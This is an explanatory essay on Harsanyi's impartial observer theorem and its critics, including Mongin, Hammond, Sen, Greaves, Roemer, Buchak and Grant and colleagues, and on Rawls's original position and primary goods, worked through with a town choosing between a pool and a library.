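His method builds on the fact that, within one life, the ratio between two gains in vNM utility is the rate at which the person would trade probability of one gain for probability of the other. Ana, for example, is indifferent between moving 20 percentage points of probability from R to Q, worth 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to her, and moving 30 points from Q to P, worth 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

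We can now ask the same kind of question about two lives. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% chance of being Ana under R and a 50% chance of being Ben under P, each person's least favourite plan. We offer her a choice between two improvements.

| | Ana under R | Ana under P | Ben under P | Ben under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Improve Ana's chances | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
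| Improve Ben's chances | 50% | 0% | 35% | 15% |

Moving 30 percentage points from "Ana under R" to "Ana under P" is worth 0.30 × 1 on the observer's scale. Moving 15 percentage points from "Ben under P" to "Ben under R" is worth 0.15 × r. If she is indifferent between the two improvements, then 0.15r = 0.30 and r = 2. The three original plans then have sums of 1 for P, 1.8 for Q and 2 for R, so the town should build the library (R).

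This result depends on how many points for Ben she would ask for in exchange for Ana's 30. R has the largest sum if she would accept fewer than 20, P if she would ask for more than 45, and Q, the compromise, if her figure is in between. For example, if she asked for 30, r would be 1 and Q would have the largest sum.

The two improvements change how Ana and Ben would fare, but leave the odds of being Ana or Ben at 50% each. As long as those odds stay even, the zero points of the two scales don't affect the observer's choices, so we can't tell from her choices which neighbour is better off. In Hammond's extended original position, the observer can also compare being Ana for certain with being Ben for certain, so her choices give level comparisons as well as unit comparisons.

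Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Ana under R and being Ben with a 25% chance of R and a 75% chance of P, and also between being Ana under P and being Ben with a 75% chance of R and a 25% chance of P. Ana's worst plan then sits a quarter of the way up Ben's scale, and her best plan sits three quarters of the way up. Ana's range is half the length of Ben's, so r is again 2. If we set "Ben under P" at 0, the observer's values for the six pairs are as follows.

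| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ana | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| As Ben | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

We can now use the table to compare Ana's and Ben's welfare levels. Ana is better off than Ben under P but worse off under R. Under Q they are close, with Ben slightly ahead. The plans rank in the same order by average as they did by sum.

Hammond uses uneven odds only to measure the observer's preferences. He still considers the position with even odds the appealing one for making the moral judgement. He does not claim that a second observer would give the same answers. His repair fixes r for one observer at a time, and only if that observer has preferences between all these lotteries, which Hammond assumes.

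### Why the odds should be equal

Mongin identifies Harsanyi's step from ignorance to equal chances as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which is controversial even among people who assign probabilities to almost everything else. Leonard Savage, and later Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, argued that a person with consistent preferences acts as if she had probabilities, but their axioms do not determine which probabilities she should have.

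A well-known difficulty with Laplace's principle is that its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose 900 of the town's 1,000 residents want a pool and the other 100 want a library. If the observer treats herself as equally likely to be any resident, she has a 90% chance of wanting a pool. If she considers only two possibilities, being a swimmer or being a reader, the principle makes that chance 50%. Harsanyi tells her to count persons, which gives 90%, but ignorance alone is no reason to count persons rather than types of person.

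Rawls, who ruled out probabilities altogether, objected that there are "no objective grounds in the initial situation" for assuming equal chances. Mongin points out an intermediate position, in which the chooser has probabilities but they need not be equal.

The observer's odds might come from evidence. On Harsanyi's causal reading, she knows which influences shape people's preferences, so Mongin suggests that she might also know how common those influences are and use their frequencies as her odds. This would give a weighted sum of utilities, with no reason to expect equal weights. In a large town this can be harmless, because weighting each kind of background by its share of the population is one way of counting every resident once. But if Ana and Ben are the only people affected, and backgrounds like Ben's are twice as common in the country as backgrounds like Ana's, Ben's utility would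 get twice the weight of Ana's. It is hard to see why how many people elsewhere resemble Ben should matter to which plan their town picks.

### Larger gains or better odds

If the odds can vary and we do not know them, we can no longer infer r from the observer's choices between plans. She multiplies each person's gains by the probability of being that person, so we can infer only the product from her choices.

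Suppose we learn that she counts each of Ben's units as much as two of Ana's when she chooses among plans and lotteries over plans. At least three different observers would choose this way.

| Chance of being Ana | Chance of being Ben | r | Ana's weight : Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 : 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 : 2 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1 : 2 |

All three observers rank R first, then Q, then P. The observer with an equal chance of being either person thinks Ben gains twice as much from his favourite plan as Ana does from hers. The observer with a 1/3 chance of being Ana and a 2/3 chance of being Ben thinks their gains are equal, but expects to be Ben. The observer with a 1/5 chance of being Ana and a 4/5 chance of being Ben thinks Ana gains twice as much as Ben, but still ranks the plans as Ben would because being Ben is so much more likely. Ana might accept the first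 observer's reason for building the library, but she would have good grounds to reject the other two observers' reasons.

Decision theorists face the same difficulty with everyday choices. Someone who would rather win $100 if she falls ill than $100 if she stays well may think illness is more likely, or she may have more use for money when she is ill. Hammond explains that the standard theories of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann avoid the problem by assuming that some prize could be received, unchanged, whatever happens, and can therefore serve as a common measure.

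Behind the veil, the chooser may turn out to be Ana or Ben, rather than ill or well, and no such common prize is available. To show why, Hammond adapts Sen's example of the Muslim and the Hindu to a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan. The cricket enthusiast could not experience the baseball fan's bafflement at a cricket match. When the chooser may turn out to have either person's tastes, an outcome for one person may have no counterpart for the other. If the odds are stated, however, she doesn't need a common prize, because her trades between the stated probabilities show how large she thinks the gains are.

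### When the observer supplies her own odds

Mongin uses this to prove a version of the theorem that doesn't assume equal chances. His observer has one set of preferences over lotteries that state the probability of being each person, as in the extended original position, and another over arrangements that leave those probabilities out. These arrangements specify what Ana and Ben would each face, but the observer has to rely on her own beliefs about how likely she is to be either of them. Her moral preferences follow her ranking of these arrangements.

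Both sets of preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and each person has at least one outcome they prefer to another. When two arrangements differ only in what Ben would face, the observer ranks them as Ben does. The remaining assumption, which Mongin calls probabilistic consistency, connects the two sets. If she considers only the outcomes for one person, she ranks them the same way whether or not anyone has stated her chance of being that person.

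These assumptions imply that her moral ranking follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities, where each weight is her own probability of being that person. For each observer, the two sets of preferences together fix the weights uniquely. They also fix the utilities, apart from a common unit and the zero of each scale. This answers the objection about arbitrary rescaling, because if Ben's utilities alone were stretched, they would no longer fit what she chooses when the odds are stated.

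An example shows how the observer's choices separate her beliefs from the gains. When we state the odds, she trades 30 points of probability for Ana against 15 for Ben, so r is 2. We then leave the odds unstated, and she is indifferent between giving Ana a 60% chance of her best plan instead of her worst and giving Ben a 15% chance of his best instead of his worst. Write p for her probability of being Ana. Ana's improvement is worth p × 0.60 × 1, and Ben's is worth (1 − p) × 0.15 × 2. These are equal when p is 1/3, so she believes she is twice as likely to be Ben as Ana. Each of Ben's units therefore counts for four of Ana's, because his gain is twice as large and she thinks she is twice as likely to be him.

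This version doesn't restrict what the observer believes, so her weights will usually be unequal. Mongin grants that readers may find this surprising or even unpalatable, but he sees it as the consistent result of treating impartiality as ignorance. If the observer is supposed to judge without knowing who she is, her judgement has to depend on her beliefs about who she might be.

The observer's odds of 1/3 and 2/3 are a weak basis for a norm that Ana and Ben are supposed to live under. Evidence can support or undermine a belief about a real event, but the observer will never turn out to be Ana or Ben, so nothing could show that her odds were wrong. If the town built the library based on those odds, Ana could object that her interests had counted for less because of somebody's hunch.

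The other option is to require equal odds on ethical grounds, to give everyone the same consideration. Karni (1998) did this in a theorem similar to Mongin's, by adding an axiom that the observer gives each individual equal probability. Karni and Weymark (2024) also derive equal weights from axioms, in a defence of relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities after scaling each person's to run from 0 to 1.

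Mongin objects that someone who assumes impartiality as equal treatment at the outset has already assumed the equal weights, and is left with something that hardly looks like an argument for utilitarianism. He doesn't deny that the principle is sound. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive utilitarianism from premises its opponents accept. It matters less to someone who wants a fair procedure for choosing among P, Q and R, because she can state openly that each person gets the same odds and defend this on its merits, though equal odds still leave r undetermined.

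### Making a comparison or recording one

One reply to critics such as Sen is that the observer's choices reveal how she compares people. Karni and Weymark report that the economist Ken Binmore has advocated reading Harsanyi's aggregation theorem this way. On this view, the weights represent the comparisons implicit in her choices, just as Ana's choices between lotteries show how much more she wants P than Q.

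But the observer's choices can reveal how she compares two people's gains only if she compares them. Suppose she has never thought about whether the library means more to Ben than the pool means to Ana. When we ask how many points of probability for Ben she would accept in exchange for 30 for Ana, she has to find some basis for an answer. She might ask how often each of them would use the building, what else each could do instead, and how they would feel if they lost. Anyone comparing the two gains directly would ask the same questions. If she answers 15, she has concluded that Ben's gain is worth twice as much as Ana's. The imagined lottery gives her a reason to think about the comparison and a way to state her conclusion as a number, but it gives her no new evidence about Ana or Ben.

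Hammond accepts that the comparison is built in from the beginning. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin, 2019), he says that he had grown disenchanted with treating each person's utility function as basic and adding comparisons afterwards. In Vickrey's and Harsanyi's arguments, as he sees them, a person's utility is an estimate of the ethical value of becoming that person, so Ana's and Ben's scales don't have to be joined in a separate step.

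On this account, the comparisons are partly ethical. Hammond's example is that a few extra euros are worth less when a rich person spends them on a bottle of wine than when a poor mother spends them on medicine that could save her child. He agrees with the economist Lionel Robbins that such claims are "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact". Harsanyi hoped they were matters of fact that psychology might one day settle. Either way, the observer needs the value judgement or the psychological knowledge before she can answer the question about lotteries.

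The equal-chance procedure therefore records the chooser's comparison between Ana and Ben. We can also use it to check whether her comparisons are consistent, since she can arrive at r by more than one route. Suppose she trades 30 points for Ana against 15 for Ben, which makes r equal to 2. She then says that being Ana under R is as good as being Ben with a 25% chance of the library, and that being Ana under P is as good as being Ben with a 50% chance of it. These answers make Ana's range a quarter of Ben's, so r would have to be 4. She has to change at least one answer, and she will have to think again about Ana and Ben to decide which.

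## Deciding how the chooser treats risk

When the observer trades 30 points of probability for Ana against 15 for Ben, she is choosing between gambles, so her answer may depend on how she feels about gambling as well as on how large she thinks the two gains are. Ana's and Ben's own utilities may also reflect their feelings about gambling, since Ana's score of 0.6 for Q came from finding the gamble she would accept in its place.

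Suppose the observer has settled on r = 1, and the town then learns that it can't afford Q. It can still split the money between a very small pool and a very small library. Call this plan S, replacing the earlier plan S, and suppose it is worth 0.45 to each neighbour. The plain sum is 0.9 for S and 1 for P, so P beats S, and so does R. If we take the square root of each utility before adding, P still scores 1, but S scores 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34, so S beats P. Both calculations respect Ana's and Ben's rankings of the plans, because a larger number always has a larger square root, and both treat the two neighbours alike.

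When we add square roots, the ranking also depends on where we set zero. If we raise all the utilities by 1, the plain sums rise by 2 and keep their order. But the square roots now add up to 2.414 for P and 2.408 for S, so P is ahead again. Anyone who adds square roots has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero, and neither the lottery method nor r determines that. Below, each neighbour's worst plan stays at zero.

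### Whether vNM utility measures welfare

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi wasn't justified in calling the observer's total a sum of welfare, and Weymark later formalized the objection. Ana's vNM utilities represent how she ranks lotteries, but it doesn't follow that they measure how well her life goes. When outcomes are certain, the cubes or square roots of those utilities would represent her ranking equally well.

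Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark illustrate the point in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) by supposing that welfare is the cube of vNM utility. In the original choice between P, Q and R, Q would then give each neighbour a welfare of about 0.22, for a total of 0.43, while P's total would be 1. Harsanyi's observer with r = 1 still chooses Q because her preferences haven't changed, but she is no longer choosing the plan with the most welfare.

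The difficulty remains even if we start with comparable measures of welfare. In a chapter of the same volume, Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark rework Harsanyi's aggregation theorem using such measures. They find support for weighted utilitarianism only if a person's welfare from a gamble equals the expected value of the welfare from its outcomes, which in their view expected utility theory does not require.

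In 1976 Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they are not vNM numbers. The other answers that they reflect his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are. Harsanyi thought Sen was quibbling about words. He replied in 1977 that if we use Ana's vNM utilities to represent her interests whenever we compare policies, refusing to call them her welfare only disguises the fact that we are utilitarians.

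Greaves thinks the dispute is about the meaning of a word, and she defends Harsanyi on that basis. She imagines someone asking whether a cube-shaped package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no definite answer, because "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In her view, "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word didn't determine exactly how much better. On this account, Harsanyi gave the word a more precise meaning and then showed that, with this meaning, a weighted utilitarian rule follows from his assumptions.

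Sen's objection would have more force if we had another definite scale for welfare. Greaves considers counting the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, or measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness. But there might be many small steps between two very happy states and few between two miserable ones, even if the second difference matters just as much to the person. The vNM scale comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it has some connection to how much a change matters. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either meant something that agrees with the vNM scale or meant nothing definite enough to contradict it.

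How much this helps depends on why someone consults the observer. If the observer's choice is itself the moral standard, the town can follow it without deciding whether vNM utility deserves the name "welfare". But suppose the town aims to produce as much welfare as possible. If the meaning of "welfare" is unsettled and the square-root scale is one acceptable reading, then P produces more welfare than S in one sense and less in another. Greaves answers that arbitrary transformations of the vNM scale are less natural candidates for the meaning of "welfare" than the scale itself. This is a reason to prefer P, though hardly a decisive one.

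### Roemer's cheerful gambler

Elsewhere in the volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, the economist John Roemer argues that the impartial observer is not a utilitarian. In his example, Alicia gets a welfare of √x from receiving x dollars for certain. She is usually low, but gambles cheer her up, so her welfare from facing a lottery is the square root of its average payout. Alicia always chooses what gives her the most welfare, so she chooses the highest average payout. Her vNM utility for x dollars is therefore x. Bogdan is exactly like her, and they agree that a unit of welfare is worth the same in either life.

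Suppose the observer has $100 to divide between them. Under Harsanyi's theorem, she adds up their dollars, with a fixed weight on each person's. If the weights are equal, she doesn't care who gets the money. But an even split produces the most welfare. The total is 14.1 when each person has $50, and 10 when one person has all $100. Roemer points out that fixed weights can't solve this, because the welfare Alicia gets from another dollar depends on how many she already has. The observer could pick new weights each time she sees the options, but then she could use the rule to justify almost any division.

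Roemer finds the same gap in the choices Alicia makes for herself. If a coin toss will decide whether she or Bogdan gets $100, she sees no advantage in agreeing beforehand to share it, because her average payout is $50 either way. But the average of the welfare levels attached to the sure amounts is 5 without the agreement and 7.1 with it.

The example relies on a measure of Alicia's welfare that we know independently of her choices. Roemer stipulates one, but Greaves doubts that ordinary talk about welfare supplies one. A defender of Harsanyi could also object that the outcomes are incompletely described. If gambling cheers Alicia up, $50 from a gamble brings her excitement that a gift of $50 does not, so a full description would treat them as different outcomes. But the more finely we divide the outcomes, the less we can learn from her choices, because two gambles will seldom share an outcome.

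### Tossing a coin between the pool and the library

Harsanyi combined the imaginary lottery over whether the observer will be Ana or Ben with any real lottery the two face, such as the town tossing a coin to decide between P and R.

Many people would think the coin toss fairer than choosing P, because it gives Ben a chance. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between them, because either way she has a one-half chance of being the person who gets what they want. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in 1967, and Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra restate it for the impartial observer in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. They note that societies use lotteries to decide who is drafted, who gets into a popular school and who gets access to a kidney machine, presumably for fairness.

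Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a further lottery would be unnecessary because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. He also doubted that randomizing makes an allocation fairer. But nobody held the lottery he describes. If the town chooses P, Ben has no chance of getting a library, and it seems odd to tell him that an imaginary observer might have been Ana.

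Another reply, which Broome developed, is to include the method of allocation in the outcome. "Ana gets the pool after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the pool because the council picked her" are then different outcomes, and the observer can give the first a higher utility without violating the vNM axioms. But she has to decide how much a fair procedure is worth before she can assign the utilities.

### A sum of transformed utilities

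Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra let the observer prefer real lotteries over plans to imaginary lotteries over identities, or the reverse, whereas Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between them. They keep the principle of acceptance. They also keep the independence axiom for Ana and Ben when they face real lotteries, and for the observer when facing imaginary ones.

The resulting formula is easiest to build up one person at a time:

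1. When the observer imagines being Ana, acceptance makes her rank real lotteries as Ana does. The value she puts on being Ana therefore rises whenever Ana's expected utility, U, rises, and we can write it as φ(U), where φ is some increasing function.
2. She does the same for Ben, possibly with a different function.
3. Independence over identity lotteries then makes her average the two values, using her chances of being Ana and Ben as weights.

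Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which each φ is a straight line. Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra call the general form generalized utilitarianism. They prove that φ curves downwards, as a square root does, exactly when the observer prefers real "life chances" to "accidents of birth". If she is indifferent between them, φ is a straight line, as in Harsanyi's rule.

The table shows scores for the plans and the coin toss, with equal odds and the same φ for both neighbours. It gives sums rather than averages because dividing by two would not change the ranking.

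| What the observer adds | P | Coin toss between P and R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Square roots | 1 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Squares | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The observer who adds square roots ranks the coin toss first. Ana and Ben also prefer it to S, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The observer who adds squares prefers to settle everything in the imaginary lottery. Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra explain that if people find real risks very distressing, an observer who doesn't much mind imaginary ones might prefer a society where everyone knows their fate from birth. Distinguishing the two kinds of lottery therefore doesn't determine whether the observer will favour equality.

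The function φ can also differ between people. Suppose the observer thinks that being Ana with a pool is as good as being Ben with a library, and that being either one without that building is equally bad. If Ana is comfortable with gambles and Ben hates them, the observer might prefer to face the coin toss as Ana. Harsanyi's formula does not allow this, because it values the toss at 0.5 for both. If φ is a square root for Ana and a straight line for Ben, the toss is worth 0.71 to the observer as Ana and 0.5 as Ben.

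Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra compare Harsanyi's formula to a standard economic model of spending over time, which assigns one utility function to each period. That function has to describe both how much the person dislikes risk in that period and how willing they are to trade spending in that period for spending in another. Harsanyi's single function for Ben likewise has to describe both Ben's dislike of risk and the observer's willingness to trade Ben's welfare for Ana's. Adding φ lets the two vary separately.

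Requiring the observer to ignore people's different attitudes to risk is weaker than requiring her to be indifferent between identity lotteries and real ones. The 2010 version of *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* explains that an observer who doesn't mind which person faces a given risk must use the same φ for everybody, but φ can still be curved, so she can still care about fairness. If she is indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, she has to ignore both fairness and people's different attitudes to risk. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2012) again derive a rule that adds up one term per person in *A generalized representation theorem for Harsanyi's ('impartial') observer*, using a version of Harsanyi's set-up in which the lottery over identities is independent of the social alternative.

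If φ is curved, a single number such as r no longer describes the rate of exchange between Ana and Ben. For an observer who adds square roots, a small gain to someone at 0.09 counts three times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.81, whether the person at 0.09 is Ana or Ben.

### Buchak's cautious chooser

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the utilities the same but changes how the chooser uses probabilities. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she applies her theory of risk-weighted expected utility to the original position. A chooser who faces two possible outcomes starts with the utility of the worse one. She then adds the difference between the two utilities, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of the better outcome. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious chooser uses a weight lower than the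 probability.

Suppose she squares the probability of the better outcome. Under P she has an even chance of 1 or 0, so P is worth 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. S is worth 0.45 whoever she turns out to be, so she prefers S. She gives a weight of 0.75 to whoever is worse off and 0.25 to whoever is better off. These weights depend on a person's rank, so Ben gets the larger one under P and Ana gets it under R. If the chooser gave no weight to the better outcome until it was certain, she would follow maximin, the rule usually associated with Rawls.

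Many attitudes to risk are rational on Buchak's theory, so she needs a further reason why the chooser should be cautious. She argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. People already seem to do something like this when they invest a stranger's savings. Critics can reply that we may know Ana and Ben's attitudes, and that a cautious choice has drawbacks too, since building two tiny facilities means that nobody gets a proper one.

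If Buchak's chooser combines the coin toss with her uncertainty about who she is, she faces an even chance of 1 or 0, which she values at 0.25, so she picks S. But Ana and Ben, who have ordinary vNM preferences in this example, would both prefer the toss. She would therefore overrule both of them to avoid a risk they are happy to take. The conflict might disappear if they were as cautious as she is.

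### Priority to the worse off

Juan Moreno-Ternero and Roemer argued in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority* (2008) that a veil of ignorance, which people often expect to favour whoever is worse off, can do the opposite. They added the comparisons between people that Harsanyi's model lacked, and found that the model can conflict with giving priority to the worse off when a society distributes wealth.

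Suppose Ben has a disability and gets half as much welfare as Ana from any sum of money, so that x dollars give him √x and give her 2√x. If they split $100 equally, Ana has a welfare of 14.1 and Ben has 7.1. An observer who has an equal chance of being either person and maximizes average welfare would give Ana $80 and Ben $20, because money does more for Ana. Choosing behind the veil therefore leaves Ben even worse off than an equal split, under which he already had less welfare than Ana.

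An observer has to be quite cautious to give Ben the larger share. One who adds the square roots of Ana's and Ben's welfare still gives Ana $61. One who adds logarithms, which curve more sharply, splits the money equally, and only a still sharper curve favours Ben. Buchak's chooser, who squares the probability of the better outcome, gives Ben $69.

A utilitarian can accept the $80 for Ana because money should go where it does the most good. Anyone who thinks Ben's disability entitles him to at least an equal share can take the example as a reason to doubt that a choice is fair just because the chooser doesn't know who she will be. They could require her to be more cautious, but they would then be using a conviction about who should have priority to decide how cautious she should be.

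### Separating the weights from the attitude to risk

In the choice between P, R and S, the welfare weight and the attitude to risk affect different parts of the ranking. P and R are mirror images, so the observer prefers R if r is above 1 and P if r is below 1. Her attitude to risk doesn't change this order, whether she adds utilities, adds square roots or squares probabilities.

Under a plain sum, S beats P only if r is above 1.22 and beats R only if r is below 0.82. No value of r satisfies both, so an observer who ranks S first can't simply be adding up weighted vNM utilities and must be applying some curve or some extra caution. We couldn't have inferred this if she had chosen Q when it was available, because Q has the largest plain sum for any r between 2/3 and 1.5.

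Finding out which kind of caution she has is harder. The observer who adds square roots and the one who squares probabilities both consider P as good as a plan that gives each neighbour 0.25. They would also agree if the chance of being the lucky neighbour were 10% or 90%. A test with only a best and a worst outcome would therefore not distinguish them, even though one gives Ana $61 and the other gives Ben $69. To tell them apart, we have to ask about divisions that leave both people with something.

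Even further questions may not distinguish between two observers who both add square roots. Suppose one believes that the square root of vNM utility truly measures welfare, and wants as much welfare as possible. The other believes that vNM utility itself measures welfare, but gives extra weight to people who have less. Both defer to Ana and Ben about real lotteries, so they agree about coin tosses as well as plans, whatever the odds of being either neighbour.

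To explain the choice of S to Ana, the first observer would tell her that, compared with P, she loses 0.33 units of welfare and Ben gains 0.67. The second would say that she loses 0.55 and Ben gains only 0.45, but that Ben's gain matters more because he would otherwise have nothing. Ana could answer the first observer by describing what the pool would mean to her, but to answer the second she would have to argue about whether people with less should get priority.

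## Rawls's alternative: primary goods and priority to the worst off

Rawls gives priority to people with less but tries to avoid measuring anyone's utility, so his choosers don't need a value for r. They compare people by their shares of certain goods, such as liberties and income, and judge a society's institutions by what the group with the smallest share receives.

### What the parties know and what they choose

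Harsanyi's observer is one person who ranks arrangements such as P, Q and R. In Rawls's original position, several people, called the parties, must reach an agreement. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), Rawls says that each party represents a citizen and is instructed to do the best they can for that citizen. The parties have no interest, whether from kindness or envy, in how the other parties' citizens fare.

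The veil hides from the parties their citizens' class, talents, aims, attitudes to risk and generation, and how rich their country is. The parties do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, such as that people respond to incentives. But a party doesn't know whether her own citizen is a surgeon or a cleaner, so she can't hold out for terms that favour her citizen's occupation.

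The parties don't choose between policies such as a pool and a library. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls has them agree on principles for the "basic structure" of society, which means its main political and economic institutions working as one system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* explains that they compare Rawls's own principles with utilitarianism and various other views. Rawls proposes two principles:

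1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that is compatible with the same liberties for everyone.
2. Social and economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and must come with positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity.

The difference principle is the requirement to benefit the least advantaged. Equal liberties and fair opportunity take priority over it, so a society may not take away anyone's freedom of conscience to raise incomes, even those of the poorest.

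Rawls also does not let the parties use probabilities. According to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975), Rawls accepted that if completely ignorant people had to use probabilities at all, it would be reasonable to assign equal ones. He objected to using them because the parties have no evidence about how many people in their society are rich or poor.

But they lack this evidence only because Rawls designed the veil that way. He could have told them how many people hold each position. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the choice between the two designs is moral and that neither man made a technical error. In his view, Rawls's version models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality.

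### Why the parties might look to the worst outcome

Maximin tells a chooser to compare the worst outcomes of her options and take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls thought this an unusual rule, but a plausible one in situations with three features:

- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- She cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
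- The other options could leave her with something she could hardly accept.

He argued that the original position has all three. Suppose the parties consider three economic systems, each with a lower-income and a higher-income group. The groups are the same size, although the parties don't know this. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of dollars.

| System | Lower group | Higher group | Average |
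|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| B | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| C | 8 | 120 | 64 |

Maximin selects A, while C has the highest average income. A party has a good reason to avoid C if people can't live decently on $8,000. This reason doesn't apply to B, since someone who can live on $30,000 can probably live on $28,000. She would prefer A to B only if she cared very little about the difference between $45,000 and $90,000. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* asks whether such assumptions hold for rational people in general or only for "somewhat eccentric persons". Rawls's case is stronger for basic liberties, since a party who risks her citizen's freedom of religion may be risking what that citizen cares about most.

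Rawls also appealed to the strains of commitment, an idea that Binmore later used differently. The parties' agreement is final, and they must make it in good faith, so each party has to consider whether her citizen could keep to the principles in any position, including the worst. Under utilitarianism, the lower group in C might have to accept poor lives because other people gain more than they lose. Rawls thought people would find such an agreement very hard to keep, so a party who foresees this can't sincerely make it. The difference principle is less demanding for the higher group in A, who forgo larger incomes but still have more than anyone else.

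Harsanyi replied that the better off could also have grounds for complaint. Someone denied a life-saving drug because an ancestor had voted to give undue priority to the worst-off person could legitimately object. Rawls's argument is also stronger against C than against B. A society could guarantee everyone $25,000 and then aim for the highest average, which would lead it to choose B without leaving anyone with only $8,000.

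Rawls came to rely less on maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls that rule and the maximin criterion of fair distribution "two very different things", and says his reasons for the criterion don't depend on the rule. In a later book, *Justice as Fairness*, he defended the difference principle as a form of reciprocity. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) explains that this defence takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark, and notes that it has had surprisingly little attention.

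On this view, people may have more than others only if this also improves the position of those who have less. Moving from A to B violates this principle, because the higher group gains $45,000 while the lower group loses $2,000. The argument doesn't require the parties to be fearful, but it won't satisfy a utilitarian, who thinks a large enough gain to one group can justify a small loss to another.

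### Primary goods in place of utilities

The parties don't know what their citizens want from life, so they can't estimate utilities. They rank principles by how securely each provides primary goods, which Rawls lists under five headings:

1. basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association;
2. freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities;
3. the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility;
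4. income and wealth;
5. the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that people normally need for a sense of their own worth.

Rawls bases the list on a view of citizens rather than on a survey of what people want. He takes citizens to have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming, revising and pursuing an idea of a good life. They need liberties and opportunities to develop these capacities, and money is useful for almost any aim. Officials can also see who has which goods without investigating anyone's state of mind.

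An index combines a person's primary goods into one number, and the least advantaged are the people with the lowest index over a complete life. In the simplest version of the theory, liberties and opportunities are already secure and the index includes only income and wealth.

Rawls contrasts his index with Arrow's formula for a person's well-being, u(x, y), where x describes the person's circumstances and y describes everything about them that affects how well off they are, including their tastes and abilities. Rawls's index is f(x, p), where p describes the features that all citizens share as free and equal members of society. Because p is the same for everybody, Ana and Ben have the same index whenever they have the same goods, even if Ben enjoys his much more.

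To apply the difference principle, we first find the group with the lowest index, then choose the institutions under which the lowest group's index is highest. Neither step requires us to decide whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

### What changes when levels matter

Applying maximin to Ana's and Ben's utilities shows the difference between comparing levels and comparing gains, although Rawls would not apply it to utilities. Let r = 1, and let zero stand for the same level of welfare for both neighbours. Suppose we then discover that Ben is better off than we thought, by 1 under every plan.

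| Plan | Ana | Ben at first | Sum | Lower utility | Ben after correction | New sum | New lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

As before, adding a constant to Ben's utilities doesn't change the ranking by sums, so Q still has the largest sum. But maximin now selects P instead of Q. Ana is now worse off than Ben under Q and R, and level with him under P, so under maximin the town should build the pool she wants.

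Unlike a comparison of sums, maximin depends only on the order of the utility levels, not on the sizes of the gains. Squaring all the corrected utilities changes those sizes but preserves the order. The sums become 2 for P, 2.92 for Q and 4 for R, so the library now has the largest sum. The lower utilities become 1, 0.36 and 0, so maximin still selects P.

Rawls considers it a serious philosophical misunderstanding to read the difference principle as maximin applied to utilities. On his view, Ana would have priority only if she belonged to the group with the smallest share of primary goods, so learning that Ben is happier than we thought would not give her priority.

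### Rawls's objection to a shared ranking of lives

Rawls could have kept utilities and compared only their levels. He examines such a theory, using Arrow's formula and an idea from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, and calls it co-ordinal utilitarianism. Kolm treats whatever makes people's preferences differ as part of what they are comparing, much as Harsanyi included tastes in a person's position. Everyone can then share one ranking of complete lives, including tastes and character, and the society aims at the highest well-being by that ranking.

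Rawls doubts that people with serious commitments could share such a ranking. He imagines a society with two groups, one that values contemplating and caring for nature and one that values self-discipline, risk and competition. Each views the other's way of life with distaste, if not contempt. The groups can agree on principles of justice and live together, but each judges lives by its own aims, and they have no common standard for ranking the two ways of life.

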